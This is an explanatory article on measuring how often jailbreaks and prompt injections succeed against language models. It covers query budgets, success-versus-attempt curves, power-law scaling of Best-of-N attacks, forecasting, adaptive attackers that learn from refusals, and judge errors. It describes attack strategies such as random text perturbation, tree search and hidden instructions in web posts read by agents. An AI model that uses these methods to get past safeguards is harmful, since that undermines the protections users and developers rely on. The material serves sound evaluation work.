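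Once somebody publishes an attack, nobody else has to build it, so a technique that took specialists months to find can take a beginner minutes to use. In a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, Anthropic therefore scores "discoverability", or how easily an adversary can obtain the technique, separately from "ease of weaponization", the effort of using it once they have it.

### The whole curve

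Plotting the attack success rate at every cap up to the one the testers used produces an ASR–budget curve, which is the main recommendation of *Fair ASR*. Its researchers ran 11 attacks with the same judge, and gave every attack that needed an attacking model the same one. Apart from attacks that ran out of fixed templates earlier, each could make up to 100 target queries per goal. These are some of the average success rates over five targets:

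| Attack | 1 query | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| TAP, which grows and prunes a tree of candidate messages | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N, which keeps making random changes to the text | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

TAP does better than Best-of-N at ten queries, they tie at 30, and Best-of-N does better at 100. A tester who published only one column could make either method look better by choosing which one. ReNeLLM leads throughout the table, but the table doesn't count its calls to the attacking model.

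*Fair ASR* also reports average target calls, the mean number of queries per goal, with a failed goal counting as the full cap. In the earlier example of 50 goals and a cap of 20, the attacker made 924 attempts, so the average is 924 ÷ 50, or 18.48. The curve already contains this number. Every goal that the attacker hasn't reached after b queries needs at least one more, so:

average target calls at cap B = the sum of (1 − ASR at b) for b = 0 to B − 1

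The attack success rate (ASR) at zero queries is 0. Anyone who has the curve of ASR against number of queries can work out the average, but many different curves have the same average.

Ehghaghi and colleagues draw a similar "risk–compute curve", with the attacker's average FLOPs on the horizontal axis. They found that extra safety training made Qwen3-4B harder for PAIR to break, but the curve shows that the model without this training resisted better at low levels of computation. Whether the training helped against PAIR therefore depends on how much computation the attacker uses.

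*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) keeps each attack's original settings rather than imposing a shared cap, because a forced budget might make the attack work in a way its designers never intended. It reports token use beside the success rate. A curve of success rate against budget partly answers this concern, since readers can look at whichever cap suits the attack. But an attacker given 100 queries may use the first five to explore, and would behave differently if given only five. The left end of a curve from a long run can therefore understate what an attacker could do on a small budget.

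*Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) reports success rates at caps of 5, 10, 20 and 40 queries. Its attack on Claude Haiku 5.5 improved from 14% at 5 queries to 31% at 40, and those figures give no sign that 31% is the most it could reach with a larger cap.

### What a single score loses

Menon and Cheng prefer to keep one number and lower it when successes come late. A failed goal scores 0, and a successful one scores:

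score = 1 − 0.2 × (additional queries ÷ maximum additional queries)²

A success on the first query scores 1 and a success at the query cap scores 0.8. The average over all goals is the discounted success rate, which Menon and Cheng want testers to publish alongside the ordinary success rate.

Very different results can produce the same score. An attack that reaches 50% of its goals on the first query and no more afterwards scores 0.50. An attack that reaches 62.5% of its goals, all on the last permitted query, also scores 0.50. The curves would show that the first attack is much better for an adversary with one query, and that the second is better for an adversary with the full budget.

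The penalty also depends on the share of the maximum number of queries that the attacker used. A success after 20 additional queries scores 0.8 if the maximum is 20 and 0.999 if the maximum is 250. Menon and Cheng gave PAIR 20 iterations and GCG 250, so their discounted scores penalize the same number of queries differently for the two attacks.

Menon and Cheng's results for PAIR show another weakness in their formula. On three older open models, the discount lowered PAIR's success rates from 17%, 31% and 60% to 13.6%, 24.8% and 48%. Each new figure is exactly 0.8 times the old one, so every success received the maximum penalty and the discount added no information. Menon and Cheng suggest that PAIR's larger discount reflects a higher cost per iteration, but their formula has no term for that cost.

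Other summaries have similar problems. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average budget used per goal by the success rate to get the average budget used per successful jailbreak. In the 50-goal example this is 18.48 ÷ 0.12, or 154 attempts. This figure is useful to an attacker who wants many successes on any goals, but an attacker with one particular goal might succeed on the first attempt or never. Ehghaghi and colleagues report the computation needed to reach half of the goals, which is infinite for any attack that reaches fewer than half. On one model, PAIR reached 42% and GCG 31%, so both scored infinity, although PAIR gained about seven times as much success per unit of computation.

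### Choosing a cap

Someone still has to decide where the curve should end, and Libon and colleagues show how much can depend on that decision. They studied antidistillation sampling, a defence that slightly corrupts a model's answers so that a copy trained on them learns badly. In the original test, the attacker could ask each of 5,231 mathematics questions once, and the defence reduced the copy's accuracy by about 40%. Libon and colleagues removed obvious repetitions from the answers and allowed more queries. At the three weakest of the five defence settings they tested, twice as many queries as questions restored almost all of the lost accuracy.

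They conclude that a result without a stated query budget reflects the assumptions about the attacker (the threat model) rather than the defence. The 40% loss came from letting the attacker ask each question only once, a limit they see no particular reason for. The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks and injections. Anthropic reports very different attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 at 1 and 200 attempts, and neither rate means much without the number of attempts allowed.

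Their "matched-utility budget" takes the cap from the behavior of honest users. Because the defence spoils some answers, an honest user sometimes has to ask again. An attacker who sees the same spoiled answers has no reason to accept a stricter limit, so the cap should be:

query budget = number of questions × average queries an honest user needs for a correct answer

If honest users needed an average of 1.5 queries per question, the attacker would get about 7,850 queries for the 5,231 questions. A defence that spoils more answers faces a larger budget, so its designers can't improve their result by making the model less useful. With this budget, the attacker restored nearly all of the copy's accuracy at the stronger settings. Libon and colleagues could estimate the average only for questions that the model solved within 16 tries, so the proper budget would be somewhat larger.

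Jailbreak testers could choose a cap in a similar way. If a safeguard often blocks harmless chemistry questions, students will rephrase them and try again, and the provider can't ban every student who does. The attacker should get at least as many tries as the provider allows those students.

This gives a minimum, and some adversaries will exceed it. Libon and colleagues also recommend comparing what the attacker could afford with its next-best alternative, such as training a similar model from scratch. They cite OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek sent its queries through disguised third-party services to avoid detection. A cap based on one honest customer's usage would be far too low for an adversary that can do that.

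## How repeated attempts change the measured success rate

More attempts can raise an attack success rate (ASR) but never lower it, because a goal counts as reached once any attempt succeeds. How fast the rate rises depends on how much the goals vary in difficulty and whether the attacker adjusts its approach after failed attempts.

Take a single goal and an attacker that learns nothing. Every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before it. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two in a row fail with probability (1 − p)², and k in a row fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The attacker succeeds at least once unless all k attempts fail, so:

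P(success within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, the attacker has about a 10% chance of success within 10 attempts, 63% within 100 and 95% within 300.

### Why the average chance of success is not enough

Most tests cover many goals, and putting the average p into the formula can give a badly wrong answer. In the table below, the attacker has an average p of 1% against each of the three imaginary targets.

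| Attempts per goal | Every goal has p = 1% | Half the goals have p = 2%, the rest 0% | 1% of goals always fall, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 1% |

A test with one attempt per goal can't distinguish between these targets. For a given average p, variation in difficulty between goals lowers the ASR over repeated attempts, so the formula with the average p gives an upper limit, reached only when every goal is equally hard.

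Anthropic measured an ASR of 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200 against Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer. If the single-attempt rate had applied to every goal and the attempts had been independent, the ASR would have reached about 98% by the 20th attempt. Some goals must have been much harder than others, or the attacker must have started repeating itself.

Variation between goals can also reverse the apparent order of two defences. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 100 goals against Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model. One defence, in which the model itself judges the request before answering, stopped 99.8% of single attempts, while the other, a separate classifier, stopped 95.6%. By that measure, the first defence looks about twenty times better. Yet the attacker succeeded at least once on 12 goals against the first defence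 and on 10 against the classifier. The classifier let through about 440 of the 10,000 attempts, all on the same 10 goals, whereas the self-checking model let through only about 20, scattered over 12 goals.

### Estimating the rate from a log

Testers who want the ASR at k attempts could run exactly k attempts at each goal and count the goals reached. Each goal then gives only a yes or a no, which is a noisy measurement. They get a better estimate by running n attempts, where n is larger than k, and counting the successes, c. The estimate for that goal is:

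estimated success within k attempts = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that all failed. The ratio C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) is the chance that k attempts chosen at random from the log all failed. The ASR at k is the average of the estimates over all the goals.

Suppose the attacker succeeds on 2 of 10 attempts at a goal, and the testers want to estimate its chance of succeeding at least once in 5 attempts. There are 252 ways to choose 5 attempts out of 10, and 56 of those sets contain no success, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Using 2/10 as p in the earlier formula gives 67%. Over many repetitions of the test, the counting method is correct on average, while the earlier formula with an estimated p is too low.

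The estimator has two limits. First, n must be at least k, as Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, so 100 attempts per goal can't give the ASR at 1,000 attempts. Second, testers must fix n in advance and keep going after a success. An attacker that moves on as soon as it reaches a goal, like the one in the earlier example of 50 goals, leaves a log with at most one success per goal.

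The attempts must also differ from each other. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their attacks had made the same attempt a hundred times, because it always produced the same message for a given goal and they had set the target to always choose its most likely words. The mistake was hard to see because every reply in the log was genuine. They turned the target's randomness back on and reran everything. They now recommend dividing the number of distinct replies per goal by the number of attempts, a ratio that was 0.97 to 1.00 in their main results after the fix. A low ratio doesn't always indicate a mistake, because a filter that blocks every message with the same canned refusal also produces identical replies.

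### How varied goals produce power laws

For any single goal, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, 10 attempts all fail in about one run in a thousand, and 20 all fail in about one in a million. The average of this chance over many goals can shrink far more slowly.

Suppose the goals' values of p lie evenly between 0 and 1. The share of goals still unbroken after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over that range:

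∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

After 9 attempts, 10% of the goals remain unbroken; after 99 attempts, 1%; and after 999 attempts, 0.1%. Each tenfold increase in attempts reduces the number of unbroken goals to about a tenth. This relationship is a power law, meaning that multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor.

The attacker succeeds on the easy goals early, so most of the remaining goals have a very small p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In this example, the chance that the next attempt succeeds on a remaining goal is 1/2 at the start, 1/12 after 10 failures and 1/102 after 100. The curve flattens here even though the target hasn't changed, which can be mistaken for the target getting better at resisting attacks.

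Researchers met this pattern in real attacks before they could explain it. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, repeatedly sent models the same harmful request with random changes to its spelling and capitalization. They used 159 requests and up to 10,000 attempts at each, and checked the apparent successes by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, gave in to 0.6% of the requests when they asked once without any changes. The ASR was 41% at 100 altered attempts and 78% at 10,000. For most models the results fitted a power law:

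−log(ASR at N attempts) ≈ a × N^(−b)

Here a and b are constants that the researchers fit to each model. When the ASR is close to 100%, the left-hand side nearly equals the share of unbroken goals.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed the same data and confirmed that each request, taken alone, followed the exponential formula. They also proved that a power law with exponent b appears if the number of goals with a given p is proportional to p^(b − 1) as p approaches zero and, under mild conditions, only if it is. If p is spread evenly, as in the calculation above, b is 1. If hard goals are more common than that, b is smaller and the curve climbs more slowly.

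The same explanation also covers an exception, Llama 3 8B, against which the attack success rate rose faster than any power law. The attack had broken every request within the budget, so no group of nearly impossible requests slowed the rise in the average.

Researchers dispute whether real results follow a true power law. Biroli (*Escaping Alignment*, 2026) ran 10,000 attempts at each of 400 goals and measured the exponent at different points along the curve. It rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, and showed no sign of levelling off. With an exponent of 0.1, making ten times as many attempts reduces the share of unbroken goals by about a fifth, while with an exponent of 2 it reduces that share by a factor of 100. Biroli gets a better fit by assuming that the logarithm of p follows a bell curve, which implies fewer extremely hard goals than a power law requires.

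The number of goals also affects the curve. Once an attacker has broken almost everything in a set of 400, the curve depends on the one or two hardest goals, and the chance that each of these remains unbroken falls exponentially with more attempts. The ASR then rises sharply towards 100%. Other researchers had reported this rise as a change in how the attack works, but Biroli could move it to larger budgets by including more goals. Someone who tests 50 goals will see it at a smaller budget than with 400.

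### Forecasting beyond the tested budget

Adversaries can often make more attempts than testers can, so researchers try to predict the attack success rate (ASR) beyond the number of attempts they tested. Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to results from 1,000 attempts and predicted the ASR at 10,000 for text, or 7,200 for images and audio. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. They were consistently too low for the models that ended up with a high ASR, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

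Feng and colleagues start from 100 attempts per goal and predict the ASR at 1,000. The simplest method estimates p for each goal as successes divided by attempts and puts it into the independence formula. Any goal with no success in 100 attempts then gets p = 0 and stays unbroken forever. Feng and colleagues instead assume that the values of p follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimate its shape from all the goals together. Their best-performing prediction is:

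ASR at N = 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n ÷ N)^α

The constant α comes from the fitted curve and depends on how many goals have a p close to zero. If the ASR is 60% at 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the formula predicts 84% at 1,000 attempts and 94% at 10,000.

The formula was tested on 12 combinations of attacker, target and judge, using 159 goals. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. Its largest error was about 6 points, again an underestimate. The formula can also be run backwards to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs for a 95% attack success rate. In three cases, it predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, while the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

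As in *Fair ASR*, the ranking of attacks changed with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text succeeded less often than a model trained to write attack strings when each had one attempt, but more often when each had 1,000 (93% versus 75%).

Feng and colleagues tested their forecasts on targets that were fairly easy to attack, with a true ASR above 70% at 1,000 attempts in all 12 cases. A developer with an ASR of 2% at 100 attempts has far fewer successes to fit a curve to, so the forecast may be less accurate. Each curve applies only to one attacker, target, judge and set of goals, and Feng and colleagues warn that it may change if the goals do. A judge that sometimes counts a harmless reply as a success will also produce more false successes as the number of attempts grows.

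Longer forecasts depend more on the assumed curve. Biroli fitted several curves to the first 100 attempts against two small Qwen models, then compared the unbroken share each predicted with actual results up to 10,000 attempts. Biroli's own curve was off by a factor of about 1.2, and Feng and colleagues' Beta curve by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other. A fixed power law was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and the judge. Biroli tested only open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

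No choice of curve can fully solve the problem of goals that haven't been broken yet. If an attacker quickly breaks 25 of 50 goals, the other 25 might be impossible, or each might have a 0.01% chance of success per attempt. Even in the second case, there is a 78% chance that 100 attempts at each remaining goal would all fail, so the two logs would probably look the same. After 10,000 attempts at each, the ASR would be 50% in the first case and about 82% in the second. The forecast for these goals depends on the shape of the curve, which comes mostly from the easier ones.

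Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn from failed attacks. Even when a model doesn't give a particular harmful answer, a developer can often calculate how likely it was to do so. A query with a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting that answer and a query with a one-in-a-billion chance will both usually end in refusal, but the first is a million times more likely to succeed.

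They also ask a slightly different question, which is how dangerous the worst query will be among many different queries that users might each send once. They take the ten highest probabilities in a small test and transform each probability p into −log(−log p). According to extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to study rare floods, these values should, under fairly general conditions, lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. They extend the line to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

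Jones and colleagues tested whether a small sample of queries can predict the most effective query in a much larger set. For each of 19 dangerous substances, they had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest probability that any single query among 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit the instructions. Their forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, whereas a simpler forecast based on a bell curve was too low 72% of the time. A forecast accurate only to within a factor of ten may still distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one.

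Repeated attempts can make a harmful answer likely even when the maximum chance per query is low. If users send 100,000 queries and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

The forecasts hold only if the later queries come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues didn't study adversaries who adapt to the model, and they never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the number of queries tested. A popular model receives billions of queries a day, which is far beyond that range.

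### When no attempt succeeds

A developer may run hundreds of attempts without a single success. The natural estimate of p is then zero, but a larger p could have produced the same result by luck. The usual way to limit it is to find the value of p at which a run of n failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

If 300 attempts at one goal all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate per attempt is 0.99%. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing a success would have been at least 95%.

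If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a more than 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once. The 300 failures can't rule out a 1% success rate, but they don't make it likely either, since the rate could just as well be zero.

| Further attempts | Success probability that 300 failures can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 30 | 26% |
| 300 | 95% |
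| 1,000 | over 99.99% |

The result in the third row holds for a test of any length. Even if every attempt fails, the data are compatible with a 95% chance that an attacker would succeed at least once in the same number of further attempts. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, testers would need about 58,400 failures in a row.

The meaning of the bound also depends on how testers divide their attempts among goals. If they try each of 300 goals once and every attempt fails, the bound applies to the average p over goals like these. A single goal could still have a p of 100%, as long as such goals are rare.

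Tests with few runs give very loose bounds on an attacker's success rate. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) report many results from only five runs, each with a confidence interval. For zero successes in five runs, the interval extends up to 43%. They warn against treating such zeros as guarantees of robustness.

### Attackers that learn from their failures

The calculations so far assume that attempts don't influence each other. This is roughly true when an attacker sends random variations of a request, but not when it reads each refusal and changes its approach.

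Jain and colleagues built 21 scenarios to study attackers of the second kind. In one, the target helps decide whether a conference should accept a paper, and the attacker controls a reply from the paper's author. In another, the target is a coding assistant that can see an earlier user's password. A program checks the target's output for the forbidden decision or text. The attacker gets up to 15 attempts, and the target starts a new conversation for each, so only the attacker has a record of earlier attempts. Three models served as both attackers and targets, and each pairing ran five times per scenario, for 945 runs in all.

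| Target | ASR counting only the first attempt | ASR within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

(The ASR here is the share of runs that succeeded. The abstract of the version that Jain and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML gives slightly higher figures for 15 attempts, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

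Repetition alone could explain most of the jump in attack success rate, so the jump does not prove that learning matters. Claude resisted all 315 first attempts, which is compatible with a success probability of up to 0.95% per attempt. Fifteen independent attempts would then give an attack success rate of up to 13%, well above the 7.9% that Jain and colleagues measured.

In a better test on three scenarios, one group of attackers could see its earlier attempts and the target's replies, and another group could not. Both groups had 15 attempts. The attackers with a memory succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, and those without one succeeded in none. In two of the 13 successful runs, the target approved code that the attacker had already repaired, which is arguably not a failure. Even without those two, the difference is large, at 11 successes against none. With so few runs and scenarios, the size of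 the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

With a learning attacker, each attempt has its own chance of success given that all the earlier ones failed. If we call these chances h₁, h₂ and so on, the formula becomes:

P(success within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_k)

If every attempt has the same chance p of success, given that the earlier ones failed, the attack success rate (ASR) after k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. But the chance can change between attempts, and the later values generally can't be calculated from the first. Suppose an attacker spends five attempts learning what the target refuses, with no chance of success, and then has a 10% chance on each later attempt. Its ASR is 0% at 5 attempts and 65% at 15. The chance can also fall, as it did for PAIR when its attacking model got stuck repeating itself.

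Dependence between attempts also undermines the other calculations. The counting formula treats the attempts in a log as interchangeable, but an adaptive attacker's tenth message depends on the previous nine. The bound of 3 ÷ n fails because the 301st attempt may use everything the attacker learned from the first 300. The same problem applies to OpenAI's GPT-Red.

Testers can make trials independent again by counting whole runs instead of attempts. If they wipe the attacker's memory after every 15 attempts, each run is a separate trial, and all the formulas work with runs in place of attempts. Jain and colleagues' attackers with a memory, for example, succeeded in 13 of 36 runs. That result doesn't show how often they would succeed in runs of 30 attempts, and in the main experiment the success curve was still rising at the cap of 15.

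Even results on separate goals may not be independent. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, built an attacker that keeps a written list of lessons from its failures and uses it on every later goal. They tested it on 50 cases in which an AI agent operates a computer and reads a forum post containing a hidden instruction. With up to 10 attempts per case, it succeeded in 24% of cases against Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% against Gemini 3.5 Flash. A fixed, human-written instruction succeeded in 4% and 0%. The difference can't be attributed to the lessons alone, because the new attacker also writes a separate instruction for each case. Because the attacker carries its lessons forward, its result on the last case depends on the 49 before it. The same cases in a different order could give a different ASR, and a confidence interval that treats them as 50 separate trials may be too narrow.

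The target's memory has the opposite effect. In another experiment by Jain and colleagues, the attacker succeeded in 31 of 54 runs when the target started afresh each time, but in only 17 of 54 when the target could see the earlier attempts. A provider that tracks a user's history may therefore face a lower ASR than a test with fresh conversations suggests, unless the adversary can open new conversations.

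### Goals that never broke

Testers often report how many attempts a successful attack needed. In the earlier example of 50 goals, the attacker achieved six, on attempts 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and 19. The average of 7.3 attempts leaves out the 44 goals the attacker failed to achieve in 20 attempts each, so it makes the target sound easier to break than it was.

Statisticians call those 44 goals censored. The testers know that each would take more than 20 attempts, but not how many more, or whether the goal is possible at all. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends and some patients are still alive.

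Averaging attempts over only the broken goals can make a strong target look weaker than a weak one. Suppose an attacker breaks 5 of 50 goals on one target in an average of 3 attempts, and 40 of 50 on another in an average of 12. The first target has the lower average, although it is more resistant. The average also changes with the cap on attempts. If the testers in the earlier example raise the cap to 200 and break ten more goals, in an average of 100 attempts, the overall average rises from 7.3 to 65, although the target is the same.

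Zhang and colleagues' median number of queries to a first success has this problem because it covers only the goals that the attacker broke, although they also report the share of goals broken. Biroli measured how leaving out hard goals changes the fitted results. For Llama 3.1 8B, the typical success rate is about 6% per attempt when the goals that the attack never broke are included. Leaving out the goals that were too hard to fit individually roughly doubles it to 13%.

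A survival curve shows the share of goals the attacker has not yet achieved after each attempt. When every goal has the same maximum number of attempts, this share is 1 minus the attack success rate (ASR) at that point. The curve is more useful when testers had to stop early on some goals, perhaps because the provider closed an account.

Suppose an attacker has ten goals. It achieves two on the first attempt, so 80% remain unachieved. The testers have to abandon three others after five attempts. The attacker achieves another on the eighth attempt, when five goals are still being tested, so four-fifths of those remain. The Kaplan–Meier estimator multiplies the two fractions, 0.8 × 0.8, to estimate that 64% of goals remain unachieved after eight attempts, which makes the attack success rate 36%. Counting the three abandoned goals as failures would give 30%, and dropping them would give 43%.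 The estimator works only if the reason for stopping is unrelated to how close the attacker was to achieving the goal. If providers close accounts just when an attack starts to work, the estimated success rate will be too low.

The curve also gives a sensible median for the number of attempts needed to break a goal, because it counts goals that were never broken. The median is the number of attempts by which half of all goals have been broken. In the 50-goal example, only 12% were broken, so the median is "more than 20". Testers can also report the figure for a smaller share, such as the 11 attempts it took to break 10% of the goals. The same method works with dollars or tokens in place of attempts.

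Hughes and colleagues used a simple version of this idea when they compared which requests were hardest for different models. They ranked all the requests that no attempt had broken as tied for hardest, so they did not have to guess how many more attempts each would have taken.

### Replaying an attack that worked

An attacker that succeeds on its 700th attempt may have found a message that works every time, or one that nearly always fails and happened to work once. Testers can find out which by sending the same message many more times.

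Hughes and colleagues replayed each of their successful attacks 100 times. On average, the text attacks worked again on 30% of replays, the image attacks on 25% and the audio attacks on 15%. These rates are much higher than the success rate of a random variation, so the search had found messages that were better than most. But the rates are far below 100%, because a long search also picks out messages that succeeded by chance.

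Replays of a fixed message to a target that starts afresh each time are nearly independent, so the first formula applies again. A message that works 30% of the time has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in nine tries. A 30% success rate is hardly a limitation for a jailbreak, since the adversary can usually ask again. It is a much greater limitation for a prompt injection in an email that the assistant will read only once.

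In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 384 attacks and sent each one 50 times to a target built on the same model, whether or not the first try worked. Most of the attacks rarely or never worked, while a smaller group worked fairly often. A single try would have misclassified many of them, because an attack that works 10% of the time fails nine tries in ten, and one that works 80% of the time still fails one in five.

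The average over all 384 attacks equals the ASR that testers would expect from trying each attack once, but it hides how much the attacks vary in how often they succeed. One attacker might write messages that each work 10% of the time, while another might write one message that always works for every nine that never do. Both score 10% on single tries, but an adversary who can test messages first and then reuse the best would much prefer the second attacker.

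Freenor and colleagues also tested whether the extra information from replaying attacks was useful. They showed a model pairs of similar attacks, one more successful than the other, and asked it to improve the attacker's instructions. The instructions improved more when they chose the pairs by success over 50 replays than by a single try.

However, replays leave fewer queries for new attacks. The experiment's 19,200 queries could have tested that many different attacks. Testers should use most of their queries on new attacks if they want to know whether any weakness exists, and more on replays once they have found one and need to know how serious it is.

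Replaying an attack can also show whether it depends on the particular target. Jain and colleagues took 62 successful runs and sent the same messages, in the same order, three times to each of their three models. The messages worked again on the original target in 67% of trials and on the other two models in 12%. Messages that had worked on GPT-5.4 also worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but messages that had worked on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A developer who replays attacks that succeeded on another model and sees few of them work therefore learns little about how well their own model would resist an attacker that adapts to it.

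## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful, so it includes the judge's mistakes. The judge can be a program, a language model or a person, but they can't all verify the same things.

A programmatic check tests for an exact condition. In a prompt-injection test, it can confirm that the target sent an email to the wrong address or revealed a planted password. It takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but it is unreliable when success depends on what a reply means. Some jailbreak tests search the reply for phrases such as "I cannot help" and count the attack as successful if they find none, so a refusal in unusual words counts as a jailbreak.

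A language model with a rubric (written criteria for success) can recognize a refusal however the target words it, but it usually can't tell whether a technical answer would work. A human expert often can, but experts are slow and expensive. Non-experts have much the same limits as the model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with human labelers, who scored whether the target had complied with the request, so malicious code that wouldn't run could still count as harmful.

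### Four meanings of success

Suppose the goal is to obtain ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until they pay. "The attack succeeded" could mean any of these:

| Meaning | Example | What can verify it |
|---|---|---|
| The target didn't refuse | It describes the history of ransomware | A search for refusal phrases, roughly |
| It gave forbidden content | It writes code intended to lock files | A model with a rubric, or a careful reader |
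| The content was correct | The code runs and locks files | An expert, or a test on an isolated computer |
| The content would help an adversary | The code is better than what the adversary could already get | An expert who knows what the adversary has |

A reply can refuse a request and still supply the forbidden content. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, describes a hand-read sample of replies that five judges had all marked as harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing, and most of these then gave the requested content. A search for refusal phrases, or a person who read only the first lines, could score them as failed attacks.

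The forbidden content a target produces can also be wrong. Complicated jailbreaks sometimes make the target less competent, which researchers call the jailbreak tax. Zhu, Wang and colleagues measured this effect in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) by running 28 jailbreaks on five benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. Testers therefore have less reason to assume that a jailbroken model's answers are useless when the model is strong.

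The hardest question to settle is whether correct content would help an adversary, as a dispute in June 2026 showed. Researchers at Amazon and other companies reportedly jailbroke Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recounts that the US Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off public access. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's report on the incident, disagreed that it was a jailbreak. In an article that Willison (2026) quotes, she says Fable had refused to review some deliberately insecure code but had agreed to fix it, which was "the model working as intended". The disagreement was about whether the model's output counted as a success for an attacker, which rereading the transcript could not have settled.

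### How a long search multiplies a judge's mistakes

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognizes, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it counts as successes. If a single attempt really succeeds with probability α, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate will on average be:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

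If a judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, a weak target with a true attack success rate of 50% will have a measured rate of 46%, which is close enough for most purposes. A strong target with a true rate of 1% will have a measured rate of 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the counted successes will be false.

Testers who know both error rates can work backwards to α:

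α = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

But for strong targets, a small error in the estimated FPR can make the corrected rate very inaccurate. If the testers in the last example thought the FPR was 1% when it was really 2%, they would calculate a true rate of 2.1%, about double the right answer.

Repeated attempts make the problem much worse, because a single false positive is enough to count a goal as reached. If the target is unbreakable and the judge's errors are independent, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives the chance of at least one false success, with the FPR in place of p:

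| Judge's false-positive rate | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 18% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 87% |
| 5% | 5% | 64% | over 99.9% |

If a judge counts one in every 100 failed attacks as a success, an unbreakable target would have a measured attack success rate (ASR) of 87% at 200 attempts. To keep this false ASR below 5%, the judge would have to make that mistake on fewer than about one in every 3,900 failed attacks.

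Real errors are rarely independent. If the judge misreads replies only on certain topics, its false positives will cluster on a few goals. A judge with a 20% FPR on one goal in twenty, and none on the rest, also averages 1%, but its false ASR cannot exceed 5%. Testers can check whether errors cluster by running the judge on many replies they know to be harmless and seeing which goals produce false positives.

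In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open-weight models and kept the replies that StrongREJECT, a widely used judge model, had scored as harmful. People then labeled 6,642 of these replies and agreed that 1,437 (22%) were harmful. Best-of-N, which makes thousands of attempts per goal, benefited most from false positives. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR of all the attacks before the researchers corrected for judge errors and the lowest afterwards.

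The title comes from a further test, in which four other judges labeled a balanced selection of these replies and did little better than chance. This result overstates how bad the judges are in ordinary use, because StrongREJECT had already flagged every reply in the selection as a successful attack. The selection therefore lacked the plain refusals that make up most of a real log and that any judge labels correctly. The judges were also older open models. The result still matters for an ASR, which is determined by the replies that a judge flags.

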